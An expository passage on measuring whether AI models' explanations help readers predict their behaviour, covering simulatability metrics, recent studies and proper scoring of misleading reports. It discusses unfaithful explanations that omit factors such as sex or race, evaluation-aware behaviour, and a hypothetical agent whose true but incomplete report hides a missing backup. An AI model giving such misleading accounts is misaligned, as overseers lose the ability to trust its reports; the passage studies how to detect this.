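Suppose 90 of 100 explanations leak. On these, they raise the number of correct predictions from 63 to 90, an accuracy gain of 0.30. On the other 10, the number falls from 6 to 4, a change of −0.20. Overall accuracy rises by 25 points, but LAS is the mean of the two groups' changes, (0.30 − 0.20)/2 = 0.05, or 5 points.

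The correction can change which explanations rank higher. Hase and colleagues used the language model T5 as the reader on multiple-choice questions about everyday knowledge. With human explanations of human answers, the reader predicted 90.1% of the answers, and LAS was 14.7 points. For one target model, which chose an answer and then explained it, the reader predicted 92.3% of the answers, slightly more than with the human explanations, but LAS was −1.3 points and not distinguishable from zero.

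LAS doesn't treat leakage as a fault. A good reason for an answer often points to the answer, and by the same reader's estimate, about 85% of the human explanations in that dataset leaked, as did about 97% in a dataset on whether one sentence follows from another. But LAS gives the leaking and non-leaking groups equal weight, so the roughly 3% that did not leak determined half of the human score on the second dataset. When Hase and colleagues repeated the training with different random seeds, this score varied between 1.7 and 5.3 points. The grouping is also imprecise, because a reader with three options will sometimes guess the right one from an explanation that reveals nothing.

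Crowdworkers again failed to identify the useful explanations. Their ratings had no clear relationship with LAS for individual items, and the best predictor of a high rating was whether the explanation alone gave away the answer. Collecting ratings may therefore reward explanations for restating the answer.

Leakage is still a problem. Poché, Jourdan and colleagues (2026), in *Limitations of Automated Simulatability*, examined tests in which a language model learns from examples and explanations how a text classifier behaves, then predicts its outputs on new texts. Half of the test items were ones the classifier got wrong, so a reader who always gave the correct label would score 0.5. On several datasets, readers given only the task description and class names scored above 0.7. They apparently shared many of the classifier's errors, and explanations added little.

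One remedy is to replace the class names with labels such as "Class_0", so that the reader can't solve the task directly. Poché and colleagues then tried an "explanation" that only revealed the hidden name, for example by telling the reader that Class_0 meant "surgeon". It scored higher than every genuine method of the same type, though it contained nothing about how the classifier decides. Hiding the name in the explanation would not fully solve the problem, since a synonym also reveals the class. Poché and colleagues recommend including a baseline of this kind in every such test, using more examples that the target model gets wrong, and choosing tasks that the reader can't easily solve alone. Their readers were fairly small models without explicit reasoning, so the size of the effect may differ for stronger ones.

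### Asking about other inputs

Leakage is much less of a problem if the reader predicts the model's answer to a different question. Hase and Bansal did this for explanations made by algorithms, and Chen and colleagues were later the first to do it for free-text explanations. Suppose a model answers "yes" to "Can eagles fly?" and explains that all birds can fly. A reader would then expect it to answer "yes" to "Can penguins fly?" If the model answers "no", it is right about penguins, but its explanation has misled the reader about the model. If it answers "yes", the explanation passes this test even though the model is wrong about penguins.

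The evaluation has four steps:

1. The target model answers a question and explains its answer.
2. Language models read the explanation and write related questions that it might settle. Chen and colleagues mixed questions from GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, because the mixture was more varied than the questions of either model alone.
3. A reader infers from the explanation what the target model will answer, or marks the question as impossible to infer.
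4. The target model answers the new questions, and the evaluator compares its answers with the reader's predictions.

The third step is more subjective than it looks. In one example, the model explains that monkeys live about 20 years and humans about 80, so a monkey would not outlive a human. Annotators disagreed about whether this explanation lets a reader predict how the model will answer "Can turtles outlive sharks?" Some thought it does, because it shows that the model compares lifespans. Others thought it doesn't, because it gives no lifespan for turtles or sharks.

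Chen and colleagues reduced this disagreement by treating prediction as *entailment*. Readers judge whether the explanation, together with the original question and answer, implies an answer to the new question. They may fill gaps with common knowledge. For example, "Omnivores can use chopsticks" implies that the model will say pigs can use chopsticks, because pigs are omnivores. If the explanation is instead "Omnivores can eat meat", it doesn't imply an answer about chopsticks, so the question is excluded. When the explanation conflicts with what readers know, they must follow the explanation, because their task is to predict the model's answer.

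The rule about common knowledge has a drawback, because the model may not share the reader's knowledge. Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, criticise one of the examples for this reason. The model explains that a hummingbird is heavier than a pea by comparing their weights, and the new question is whether a pea weighs the same as a dollar bill. To predict the model's answer, the reader has to know what the model believes a dollar bill weighs. A wrong prediction may then show only that the explanation didn't mention this belief.

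### Precision and generality

Let C* be the set of new questions whose answers the reader can infer from the explanation. Write h(x) for the answer that the reader expects to question x, and o(x) for the target model's actual answer. *Precision* is the share of these questions on which the two agree:

precision = (1/|C*|) × Σ 1[h(x) = o(x)],

where the sum runs over the questions in C*, and 1[…] is 1 if the statement in brackets is true and 0 otherwise. If the reader can infer answers to six of ten questions and five are right, precision is 5/6, or about 0.83. The other four questions have no effect on the score.

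*Generality* measures how varied the questions in C* are:

generality = 1 − average of α(x, x′) over all pairs of different questions in C*,

where α is a measure of similarity. Chen and colleagues tried BLEU, a comparison of sentence representations from a neural network, and the share of words that two questions have in common. For the last of these, take "Is it hard to find pork belly in Casablanca?" and "Is it hard to find pepperoni in Casablanca?" Without the function words, the questions contain six different words and share three of them ("hard", "find" and "Casablanca"). Their similarity is therefore 3/6, and if they were the only questions in C*, generality would be 0.5.

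Chen and colleagues tested GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 on two tasks. StrategyQA consists of yes/no questions that take several steps of reasoning, and in the Stanford Human Preference task (SHP) the model picks the better of two responses to a post. The models gave their reasoning either before the answer or after it. This was the precision in per cent:

| Model and order | StrategyQA | SHP |
|---|---|---|
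| GPT-3.5, reasoning first | 77.3 | 86.3 |
| GPT-3.5, answer first | 76.8 | 85.2 |
| GPT-4, reasoning first | 81.1 | 93.0 |
| GPT-4, answer first | 83.9 | 91.5 |

The average on StrategyQA was about 80%, so about one in five of the readers' expectations was wrong. Chen and colleagues had thought reasoning written before the answer would be more precise, but found no clear difference. GPT-4 did better than GPT-3.5 on both tasks. People were the readers on StrategyQA, but GPT-4 was the reader on SHP, so GPT-4's SHP figures come from the model predicting its own answers.

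To check whether precision can distinguish good explanations from bad ones, Chen and colleagues made models explain the answer they had not chosen, using StrategyQA questions that the models normally answered correctly. Precision was 38.2% for these explanations and 83.4% for normal ones. Each question has two possible answers, so 38.2% is below the 50% expected by chance, and the forced explanations misled readers more often than they helped. Precision clearly detects explanations of the wrong answer, but this is an easy test because the explanations that matter in practice differ much less.

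They also compared GPT-4 with human readers using Cohen's kappa, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for chance-level agreement. On StrategyQA, kappa was 0.486 between GPT-4 and a person and 0.504 between two people. GPT-4 could therefore stand in for a human reader about as well as another person could, though people agreed only moderately with each other. Later studies show that the choice of reader can change the results.

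The best-known finding is that precision had almost no correlation with plausibility. People rated how factually correct and coherent the explanations were, and Chen and colleagues compared these plausibility ratings with precision across four explanations of the same input. The correlation was 0.012, while different people's plausibility ratings correlated at 0.388. Chen and colleagues concluded that training models to produce explanations people like might not make the models more predictable. Noise in the plausibility ratings can't account for such a low correlation, but noise in precision may have hidden a modest one, since each explanation had only about six usable questions.

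Precision had almost no correlation with generality either. An explanation that lets a reader predict the model's answers to many different questions is no more likely to make those predictions correct, so neither score can replace the other.

### Uplift and normalised simulatability gain

A precision of 80% is hard to interpret without knowing how well readers would have done on their own. They might predict many answers just by assuming that the model knows the facts. Chen and colleagues ran the test only with explanations, as *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* (2026) notes before returning to a design with two phases. *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally* (2026) describes the same design formally. Let x be the original input, y the model's answer, e its explanation and x′ the changed input. The reader P predicts the model's answer to x′ twice:

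without the explanation: P(x, y, x′)

with the explanation: P(x, y, e, x′)

*Uplift* is the difference between the reader's accuracy in the two phases:

uplift = accuracy with the explanation − accuracy without it.

Mayne and colleagues call this quantity simulatability gain. They also divide it by the largest gain that was possible, which gives the *normalised simulatability gain* (NSG):

NSG = uplift / (1 − accuracy without the explanation).

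If an explanation raises accuracy from 70% to 79%, uplift is 9 points. The reader was wrong on 30% of the questions at first, so NSG is 0.09/0.30 = 0.30, which means that the explanation removed 30% of the errors on balance. Other cases show how the two measures differ:

| Accuracy without | Accuracy with | Uplift | NSG |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70% | 79% | +9 points | 0.30 |
| 90% | 93% | +3 points | 0.30 |
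| 70% | 64% | −6 points | −0.20 |
| 98% | 96% | −2 points | −1.00 |

NSG makes it easier to compare easy and hard sets of questions, because an explanation can add very little when readers already predict almost everything. NSG is 1 if the explanation makes every prediction correct, 0 if it makes no difference and negative if it misleads on balance. The disadvantage, shown in the last row, is that two wrong answers in a hundred produce an alarmingly low score when readers start near 100%. Mayne and colleagues warn that NSG becomes unstable in this range. A score of 1 may also be impossible, because a model that gives different answers to the same question can't be fully predicted from any explanation.

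Both measures are averages, so they can hide harm. Suppose that out of 100 questions, one explanation corrects nine of the reader's predictions and spoils none, while another corrects 15 but makes six correct ones wrong. Each explanation has an uplift of 9 points, but the second misleads a reader whose decision depends on one of those six. Recent studies of current models, such as *Would this change your answer?* (2026), compare against an unaided reader, and some find negative uplift.

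### How precision favours narrow explanations

Each measure leaves something out:

| Measure | What it rewards | What it ignores |
|---|---|---|
| Plausibility rating | Text that people find convincing | What the target model does |
| LAS | Help in predicting the explained answer, with leaking and non-leaking items weighted equally | The model's answers to other inputs |
| Precision | Correct expectations where the explanation settles a question | Questions it leaves open, and what the reader could have guessed |
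| Generality | Variety among the questions it settles | Whether the expectations are correct |
| Uplift | Better predictions than the reader makes alone | How much improvement was possible, and harm that gains elsewhere offset |
| NSG | The net share of the reader's errors that the explanation removes | Harm that gains elsewhere offset |

The gaps in precision matter especially because they favour explanations that support few predictions. Suppose the bank's model must decide ten loan applications, and a reader without an explanation can only toss a coin. One explanation is "I rejected this applicant because he is 19, has no income and wants half a million pounds." It lets the reader predict the decisions on two nearly identical applications, both correctly. Another is "I reject anyone who wants to borrow more than four times their income." It lets the reader predict all ten decisions, nine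 of them correctly.

Precision is 2/2 for the narrow explanation and 9/10 for the broad one, so the narrow one scores higher. If the reader has to predict all ten decisions, the narrow explanation gives two correct predictions, and tossing a coin for the other eight gives four more on average. Accuracy rises from 50% to 60%, for an uplift of 10 points and an NSG of 0.2. The broad explanation raises accuracy to 90%, for an uplift of 40 points and an NSG of 0.8.

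Hase and Bansal found a real case of this. A model had classified "A bittersweet film, simple in form but rich with human events" as positive, and the Anchor method gave only the word "bittersweet" as the condition for this output. In the edited sentence, "teary" replaced "bittersweet", so the explanation no longer applied. A test that let participants skip the question would not have penalized the explanation.

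Generality only partly offsets this. The narrow explanation would score low on generality because the two loan applications are nearly identical, but there is no rule for how much generality should make up for lost precision. A sweeping false explanation such as "all birds can fly" can also score well on generality.

Precision resembles the consistency score for summaries, because in both cases the questions come from the text being scored. Suppose the bank's model also rejects everyone under 25, but its explanation mentions only the ratio of loan to income. If the new questions vary only the loan and the income of a 40-year-old applicant, the explanation can reach full precision while the reader learns nothing about the age limit. Uplift on these questions would not reveal the omission either. The sampler has to include applicants under 25 to detect it, even though the explanation gives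 no reason to ask about them.

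## Do AI models' explanations help readers predict them?

Most studies that compare a reader's predictions with and without an explanation find that models' own explanations help. The average benefit ranges from about three percentage points to more than twenty, though for some models and tasks the explanations make no difference or make predictions worse. Tools that read a model's internal activity gave no benefit in a similar test. Much of this variation comes from what the readers had to predict and what they already knew.

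### Decisions about similar people

Mayne and colleagues published the broadest of these tests in February 2026. They collected answers and explanations from 18 models, ranging from small open ones to GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro. Every question had two possible answers. Six of the seven datasets were tables in which each row describes a person, such as a patient who may have heart disease or an employee who may soon resign. A template turned each row into a short description. The questions in the seventh, Moral Machines, are about whom a self-driving car with failed brakes should hit.

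The counterfactual for a tabular question was another real row that differed from the original in at most two features. Earlier methods edited one feature at a time, which can produce unrealistic combinations. One edit created an executive on an entry-level salary, and another created a patient in her thirties whose menopause came at 40 or later. The test had 7,000 pairs, 1,000 from each dataset.

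Five language models acted as readers and predicted each new answer without and with the explanation. These are the averages over the five readers for some of the targets:

| Target model | Accuracy without | Accuracy with | Uplift | NSG |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3 0.6B | 65.7% | 69.5% | +3.8 | 11% |
| Gemma 3 4B | 70.4% | 81.2% | +10.8 | 37% |
| GPT-5.2 | 72.5% | 82.1% | +9.6 | 35% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 74.0% | 81.4% | +7.4 | 28% |
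| Gemini 3 Pro | 71.6% | 79.7% | +8.1 | 28% |

The first two rows are the extremes. All 18 models had a statistically significant gain, and their explanations reduced readers' errors by a net 11% to 37%. NSG rose with model size within the Qwen 3 family, but the proprietary models showed no clear trend.

NSG varied widely between datasets, which the averages don't show. It was 43% for diabetes but only 6% for Moral Machines, where all four Gemma 3 models had negative scores. Gemma 3 12B scored −30%, so readers would have predicted its ethical choices better without its explanations. NSG was also low (9% and 3%) for two models on a separate set of questions about social stereotypes. A good average on medical and financial cases is therefore weak evidence that a model's explanations of its ethical choices help readers predict them.

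A model's stated confidence may indicate how much its explanation helps. Explanations from Claude Opus 4.5 raised prediction accuracy by 16.8 points when the model reported high confidence and by 8.9 points when it reported medium confidence. The other proprietary models showed the same pattern, although across all models high confidence did not mean that the answer was more often correct.

Part of the overall gain came from correcting the readers' tendency to predict too often that the target model would change its answer. When the target kept its answer, readers without explanations predicted a change in 17% to 39% of cases, depending on the reader. Explanations reduced this to between 12% and 20%. An explanation could provide this benefit without revealing much about the particular model, because any firm argument for the first answer might lead a reader to predict the same answer again.

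### When every reader is wrong

Mayne and colleagues call an explanation highly misleading if all five readers make the wrong prediction after reading it. They report the rate of such explanations for ten of the models: 15% for the smallest Qwen model, 13% for the smallest Gemma model, and between about 6% and 9% for the rest, including 7.7% for GPT-5.2.

One of these cases is a traffic dilemma. A car with failed brakes can continue straight into a concrete barrier, killing the four men inside: two doctors, an executive and one other. Or it can swerve and kill four women with the same occupations who are crossing on a red light. GPT-5.2 chose to continue straight. Its explanation was that both options kill four people, that swerving would deliberately redirect the car at people outside its path, and that pedestrians deserve strong protection even when they cross illegally.

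A reader of this explanation would expect the same choice regardless of the people's sex. The counterfactual puts the four women in the car and the four men on the crossing. All five readers predicted that GPT-5.2 would continue straight again, but it chose to swerve. Claude Opus 4.5 gave a similar explanation and made the same switch.

The men die in both versions, which would fit a preference for sparing women, and GPT-5.2's explanation doesn't mention sex. But the test collected only one answer to each question, so the result for this pair could be due to chance. Repeated runs with two other models suggest that chance variation in answers is generally not the main reason predictions fail. A reader who always predicted the most common answer to each question would have reached an NSG of 78% for Qwen 3 32B and 91% for Gemma 3 27B, but the actual scores were about 35% for both.

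An explanation can also fail by leaving something out. Claude Sonnet 4.5 predicted that a white, never-married woman in a managerial job earned more than $50,000, and gave her occupation as the main reason. It predicted the opposite for a Black, divorced woman who was otherwise the same. Its explanation had discussed the pay gap between men and women but neither race nor marital status. Such cases may not be typical. In the income dataset, all the readers were wrong more often when the new person differed in education or occupation, but not when the person differed in race, sex or age.

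The rate of highly misleading explanations is an imperfect measure of how often explanations did harm. It includes cases in which the readers would have been wrong even without the explanation, and it leaves out explanations that misled some but not all of the five readers.

### When the output is a long text

*Counterfactual Simulatability of LLM Explanations for Generation Tasks* (Limpijankit, Chen and colleagues, 2025) treats a reader's prediction as a set of possible texts, because no reader could predict the exact wording of a summary or a page of medical advice. Suppose a model's explanation is that a summary should include the key event, and the next article is about the opening ceremony of the Paris Olympics. The reader can then rule out every summary that doesn't mention the ceremony.

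To score such predictions, GPT-4 Turbo splits the explanation into small pieces of information, called atomic units. A new input counts as predictable only if every unit applies to it. Precision is then

precision = units that appear in the model's new output / all units in the explanation.

If an explanation has five units and the new summary contains four of them, precision is 0.8. Explanations of medical advice connect symptoms with recommendations, so the units about the patient have to appear in the new question, and the units about treatment should appear in the new answer.

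Student annotators applied this method to GPT-4 Turbo's own explanations:

| Task | Explanation written | Generality | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| News summaries | Before the summary | 0.52 | 0.81 |
| News summaries | After the summary | 0.49 | 0.89 |
| Medical advice | Before the advice | 0.20 | 0.51 |
| Medical advice | After the advice | 0.26 | 0.59 |

A larger automatic evaluation of Claude 3.7 Sonnet, GPT-4 and Llama 3 found the same gap. Precision ranged from 0.66 to 0.93 for news and from 0.46 to 0.66 for medical advice.

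Limpijankit and colleagues suggest that models explain skills such as summarising better than answers that depend on stored knowledge. Medical answers are also sensitive to small additions. If someone reports chest pain during exercise, a model might advise them to warm up and take it easier. If they add that they recently started taking a high-caffeine supplement, the model might tell them to stop taking the supplement. Everything in the first explanation still applies, but the advice has changed.

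The measurement also worked less well for medicine. GPT-4 Turbo split 96% of the news explanations correctly but only 57% of the medical ones. Of the new inputs it wrote, 74 of 76 news articles and 52 of 90 medical questions were predictable in the required sense. As a check, Limpijankit and colleagues had the model write new outputs that followed its explanation, and precision rose to 1.00. They conclude that the low medical scores come from the model's behaviour rather than the scoring. The check shows that a perfect score is possible, but it would not detect a unit that GPT-4 Turbo had failed to extract.

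Some of the contrast comes from the study's design. The models were prompted to keep explanations of summaries abstract and to give specific details in medical ones, so it's unsurprising that the news explanations applied to more varied inputs. The study also didn't test how well people predicted the models without explanations, and most people expect a news summary to include the key event anyway. Readers might learn more from a medical explanation with a precision of 0.5. The results therefore can't show which task's explanations are more useful.

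### Which kind of explanation helps most?

*Not All Explanations Simulate Equally*, published in June 2026, compares several explanations of the same answer. The three target models, each with 7 or 8 billion parameters, answered questions about Wikipedia passages or replied "NA" if the passage didn't contain the answer. Each of the 1,204 question pairs consisted of a question and a different follow-up question about the same passage. GPT-5-mini acted as the reader, again with and without each explanation.

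Some of the explanations came from the target models, which either reasoned step by step before answering or justified their answers afterwards. The others came from feature attribution, which alters parts of the passage and measures the effect on the answer. A template turned the result into a statement such as "The model mainly relies on the following sentences", followed by the most influential sentence. In another version, GPT-4o-mini rewrote the result in more fluent prose.

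The table shows the uplift in percentage points. A prediction counted as correct only if it matched the target's answer exactly, apart from minor differences in form.

| Explanation | Llama 3 | Mistral | Qwen 2.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Step-by-step reasoning | +24.0 | +18.4 | +22.3 |
| Most influential sentence | +16.9 | +9.9 | +14.7 |
| Most influential sentence and word | +8.9 | +8.1 | +8.8 |
| Justification after the answer | +3.2 | +2.8 | +4.5 |
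| Attribution in fluent prose | +1.7 | +2.2 | +2.4 |
| Most influential word | −0.3 | −1.1 | +0.6 |

The rewritten attributions read better than the template but were much less useful, so fluency evidently didn't help. Even the best type of explanation did some harm. Llama 3's reasoning corrected 332 of the reader's predictions but made 43 correct ones wrong.

The large gains may not reflect knowledge about the target model. The prompts printed in the study give the reader both questions and the first answer, but not the passage. An explanation that quotes the passage may therefore help just because it supplies some of the missing text. In one example, the follow-up question is about when the Office of Eastern Medicine was founded. Without an explanation, the reader predicted 1890. With the target's reasoning, the reader learned that the passage mentions only an Office of Western Medicine,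 which anyone with the passage could have noticed, and correctly predicted "NA".

Consistent with this interpretation, sentences picked at random still raised accuracy for Llama 3 by about 4.5 points, and three influential sentences helped more than one. But the one sentence chosen by attribution raised accuracy by 16.9 points, so the choice of sentence matters too. When DeepSeek-R1 replaced GPT-5-mini as the reader, the gain from Llama 3's reasoning remained large at 17.9 points, while the gain from the influential sentence fell to 3.9.

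### Odd behaviour in real conversations

Users also encounter behaviour that no benchmark was designed to test. *Would this change your answer?*, published in August 2026, introduces a procedure called CHIVE that looks for such behaviour and runs experiments to find its cause:

1. The target model answers tens of thousands of prompts, mostly from real conversations, 30 times each.
2. Another model, usually Claude Opus 4.6, reads the answers and flags unexpected behaviour.
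3. An agent tries 5 to 15 edits to the prompt. After each edit, it collects new answers and measures how often the behaviour still occurs.
4. A separate model judges how well the experiments support the agent's explanation.

One investigation concerned the function randomNum(max, min), which picks a random whole number from 0 to max − 1 and adds min, so randomNum(10, 2) returns a number from 2 to 11. Gemma 3 27B described the range wrongly in 26 of 30 answers, for instance as 2 to 9. When the agent renamed the parameters "a" and "b" without changing the calculation, the error occurred in only 1 of 30 answers. The names "upper" and "lower" also triggered the error, but "multiplier" and "offset" did not. Gemma apparently relied on what the names suggested rather than on the arithmetic.

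Investigations like this one provide test questions with known answers. Each question is a claim that a particular edit would substantially change how often the behaviour occurs. The claim counts as true if the edit changed the frequency by at least 50 percentage points, and as false if the change was at most 15 points. The false claims are plausible because the agent thought each edit was worth trying.

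The reader, Claude Opus 4.8, saw the transcript and a claim and estimated the probability that the claim was true. In other runs, it could also use one of three tools that read the target's activations, the numbers a model computes internally as it processes text. An activation oracle answers questions about activations, a natural-language autoencoder describes them in words, and a sparse autoencoder breaks them down into features with short labels.

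None of the tools improved on the transcript alone for either of the two target models. The result was the same with GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro as readers. Claude Fable 5 searched overnight for better prompts and settings for each tool, without success.

The tools improved some predictions but made others worse. Their output usually described both the relevant part of the prompt and the behaviour, but rarely connected the two. The autoencoder's descriptions contained an explicit causal statement for only 0.6% of the claims whose edit changed the behaviour. The same kinds of tools had helped in earlier tests in which researchers trained a hidden quirk into a model. Such a quirk often shows up in the activations as a concept that is absent from the prompt. But the cause of ordinary behaviour is usually in the prompt, and the reader needs to know which part it is.

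*Would this change your answer?* concedes that success on this test would not be useful in itself, because anyone with access to the model could run the edit. The test is a proxy for questions that no edit can settle, such as whether a model behaved well because it suspected it was being evaluated but never wrote that down. Failure on the easier questions suggests failure on the harder ones, provided the two are similar enough. The result covers only tools that read activations. The study excluded tools that alter them because altering them comes close to running the experiment.

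### Why the results differ

| Task | Source of the explanation | New question | What the reader has without it | Uplift in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Judging people and dilemmas | The model | A similar case | The first case and answer | +3.8 to +10.8 |
| News and medical texts | The model | An input that fits the explanation | Not tested | Not measured |
| Questions about a passage | The model or feature attribution | Another question on the passage | The first question and answer | −1.1 to +24.0 |
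| Odd behaviour | Tools that read activations | An edited prompt | The whole transcript | None |

The last row concerns tools rather than the model's own account, so it doesn't contradict the first. The readers also started with very different amounts of information. A reader without the passage can learn a lot from almost any relevant sentence, whereas Claude Opus 4.8 had the full transcript and could work out many likely causes by itself.

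A similar pattern appears within the test by Mayne and colleagues. GPT-5 mini and Gemini 3 Flash predicted 78% to 79% of answers without help and gained about 5 points from explanations. The three weaker readers predicted 65% to 68% without help and gained 11 to 12 points. The stronger readers had fewer errors to correct, but this accounts for only part of the difference, because explanations also removed a smaller share of their errors (about a quarter, compared with about a third for the weaker readers).

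The choice of new questions also matters. An explanation of a decision about one patient usually lists the factors behind it, and the next patient differs in only one or two of those factors. When Mayne and colleagues allowed up to five differences, the NSG for Qwen 3 32B fell. CHIVE selects behaviour that looks surprising and pairs it with several plausible causes, so its questions are probably harder to answer from general knowledge about models.

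Finally, "step-by-step reasoning" can refer to very different explanations. It was the best type of explanation in *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally*, but in the Qwen 3 models that Mayne and colleagues examined, it was less useful than the explanation given with the answer. The first study asked for reasoning that cited evidence from the passage, and this reasoning averaged 31 to 36 words. The Qwen 3 reasoning was the model's unedited working and averaged 722 words, compared with 135 for the explanation. A reader may well miss the decisive factor in a text of that length.

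### Do models know something about themselves that outsiders cannot learn?

An explanation might help readers predict a model because the model has what researchers call privileged access, meaning information about its own workings that nobody else can get. Or it might help because it is a sensible argument that any competent model could have written. To separate these possibilities, Mayne and colleagues replaced each explanation with one by a different family's model that had given the same answer to the same question.

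A model's own explanations did better than another model's in all five families. NSG was between 30% and 36% with the model's own explanations and between 28% and 33% with the other model's. The advantage ranged from 1.7 points for Gemma 3 to 4.3 points for GPT-5, and it remained when the other model was stronger.

In one case, GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 both predicted that an employee would soon leave her company. GPT-5.2's explanation focused on her having been there for less than three years, while Sonnet's focused on her low pay and junior position given her age and education. The counterfactual employee had a higher degree and had been there for three to five years. GPT-5.2 predicted that she would stay, while Sonnet still predicted that she would leave. All five readers predicted each model's answer correctly when they had its own explanation and incorrectly when they had the other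 model's.

Mayne and colleagues infer that models have privileged access to their own decision-making. Some of the advantage could come from hidden reasoning that a model writes before its answer. But the Gemma 3 models, which don't produce such reasoning, also had an advantage, though it was the smallest.

The same figures show that most of the benefit doesn't depend on self-knowledge, since explanations by other models achieved roughly nine tenths of the NSG. Similarly, *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally* found that Llama 3's reasoning raised accuracy in predicting the other two models by 18.2 points on average, compared with 20.3 for those models' own reasoning.

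Herrewijnen, Muscato and colleagues (2026), in *From Plausible to Actionable*, doubt on more general grounds that models have such access. They argue that a model produces its explanation by the same process as its answer, without a separate record of how it reached that answer. They also distrust tests that change the input, because even a missing comma can change a model's answer. Theirs is an opinion paper with no new experiments, and the objection about inputs is weaker against differences averaged over thousands of realistic cases. The argument about access is harder to dismiss, because an explanation can predict a model's behaviour without being a record of its reasoning.

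*Would this change your answer?* reports a different test, in which Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B each learned to predict the effects of prompt edits, training once on data about itself and once on the same kind of data about the other model. A model with privileged access should predict itself better than the other model does after training on the same data. In both cases the other model did just as well, so the study found no evidence of privileged access.

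The two results are compatible because the outsiders knew different things. In the swap experiment, the other model explained its own answer, which happened to match the target's, and had never seen the target's other decisions. An outsider that had seen GPT-5.2 assess a hundred employees might have learned that length of service affects its assessments. The swap therefore shows that a model's explanation contains information that an uninformed outsider's lacks, but not that outsiders could never obtain it. The training experiment gave the outsider a fair chance to learn, but it involved only two small models and yes/no predictions, so it leaves open whether larger models have privileged access that shows up in free-form explanations. To find out, researchers could let an outside model study many of GPT-5.2's decisions before it writes the competing explanation.

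## Does the score fall when a report is true but misleading?

Most question-answering scores do not fall when a true report misleads its reader. They give zero for a question whether the report leaves it unanswered or creates a false belief about it. A score can detect the harm if the proxy reader is allowed to draw inferences, gives a probability for each answer, and also answers the questions without the report.

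### Informed, uninformed or misled

A report *informs* the reader about a question if it moves their belief towards the true answer, *misleads* them if it moves their belief away from that answer, and leaves them *uninformed* if it doesn't change their belief.

An omission cannot mislead a proxy reader that must answer only from the text, as in *LongSumEval* and the quizzes of Sun and colleagues. This rule prevents the model's own knowledge from raising the summary's score, but it also excludes the inferences through which a true report misleads people.

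The question about the backup in the server example shows what gets lost. Suppose the manager, before reading anything, gives a probability of 0.8 that the agent took a backup. The good news in Report A raises this to 0.9. Report B says that there is no backup, so the probability falls to 0. The squared error is (p − t)², where p is the stated probability and t is 1 if there is a backup and 0 if there isn't. The agent took no backup, so t = 0:

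| What the manager read | Probability of a backup | Squared error | "Answered or not" credit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.8 | 0.64 | 0 |
| Report A | 0.9 | 0.81 | 0 |
| Report B | 0 | 0 | 1 |

"Answered or not" scoring gives Report A the same score as no report, although Report A moved the manager's belief further from the truth. Forcing a yes or no would not help, because the manager would wrongly say "yes" both before and after reading Report A, and uplift in accuracy would be zero. The change in belief could still matter, because a manager who will wipe the old server only when at least 85% sure that a backup exists would now wipe it.

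### Scoring probabilities

Stated probabilities are useful only if the reader has no reason to exaggerate them. A scoring rule is *proper* if readers expect their best score when they state what they really believe. Squared error, which forecasters call the Brier score, has this property. If a reader believes that the answer is "yes" with probability b but states p, the expected error is

b(1 − p)² + (1 − b)p² = (p − b)² + b(1 − b).

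The last term doesn't depend on p, so the reader does best by choosing p = b.

The plain distance between p and the truth is not a proper rule. A reader who believes 0.8 and says so expects a distance of 0.32, but can reduce it to 0.20 by stating 1. Under this rule, the manager would state 1 both before and after Report A, so the score would not show the harm.

Another proper rule is the negative logarithm of the probability that the reader gave to the true answer. For the backup question, the loss is 1.61 with no report, 2.30 with Report A and 0 with Report B. The two rules rank the reports in the same order, but squared error never exceeds 1, while the logarithmic loss grows without limit as a reader approaches certainty in a false answer. Under the logarithmic rule, one confident false belief can therefore outweigh many small gains.

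The evaluator also needs the reader's answers without the report. An error of 0.81 after Report A means harm for a manager who started at 0.8, but a small benefit for one who started at 0.95. The effect of a report on one question is

effect = error without the report − error with it,

which is −0.17 for Report A and +0.64 for Report B. The rate of highly misleading explanations in the study by Mayne and colleagues lacks this comparison. In *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?*, which includes it, human participants also rated their confidence in each guess from 1 to 5. Such ratings can reveal a hesitant wrong guess turning into a firm one, though a proper scoring rule needs probabilities.

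Scoring beliefs this way separates the two server reports, which tied at 4/8 when the score counted correct answers. Suppose the manager gives "yes" a probability of 0.8 on all eight questions. Report A makes the manager certain of the four good facts and raises the other four probabilities to 0.9. Report B makes the manager certain of the four bad facts and lowers the other four probabilities to 0.6.

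| What the manager read | Error on each good fact | Error on each bad fact | Average error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.04 | 0.64 | 0.34 |
| Report A | 0 | 0.81 | 0.405 |
| Report B | 0.16 | 0 | 0.08 |

With these numbers, Report A is worse than no report. Report B is much better, but it too misleads the manager about four things, which the average doesn't show. So an evaluator should also count the questions on which the error rose and measure the increase.

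### How true statements mislead

*RCMN* distinguishes invented or altered content from two ways to mislead without stating anything false: leaving out or selecting information, and encouraging a conclusion that the evidence doesn't support. In Report A, the omission leads to the unsupported conclusion, because the manager takes silence about the backup as a good sign.

People normally make inferences of this kind in conversation. In 1975 the philosopher Paul Grice wrote that listeners expect a cooperative speaker to be truthful, relevant and clear, and to give as much information as the purpose of the conversation requires. A manager who expects the agent to give that much information will assume that it would have mentioned a missing backup.

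How far the belief should move depends on how likely such a mention is. Let m be the probability that the agent mentions a missing backup, and suppose it never mentions a backup that went as planned. By Bayes' rule, the probability of a backup after a silent report is

0.8 / (0.8 + 0.2 × (1 − m)).

If m is 0, silence gives no evidence about the backup and the probability stays at 0.8, while an m of 1 raises it to 1. The 0.9 in the example corresponds to m = 5/9, which means the manager thinks the agent would mention a missing backup slightly more than half the time.

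This inference is harmful only if the manager is wrong about the agent's habits. If 80 of 100 moves have a backup, the manager's squared errors without reports add up to 16. If the agent mentions 5/9 of the missing backups, the total falls to 8. If it never mentions them but the manager still raises the probability of a backup to 0.9 after every report, the total rises to 17.

Even in the favourable case, about nine of the 100 reports leave the manager more confident in a backup that doesn't exist. One misled reader is therefore weak evidence against a way of writing reports. The evaluator has to average over many sources to find out whether omissions in reports written that way systematically mislead readers.

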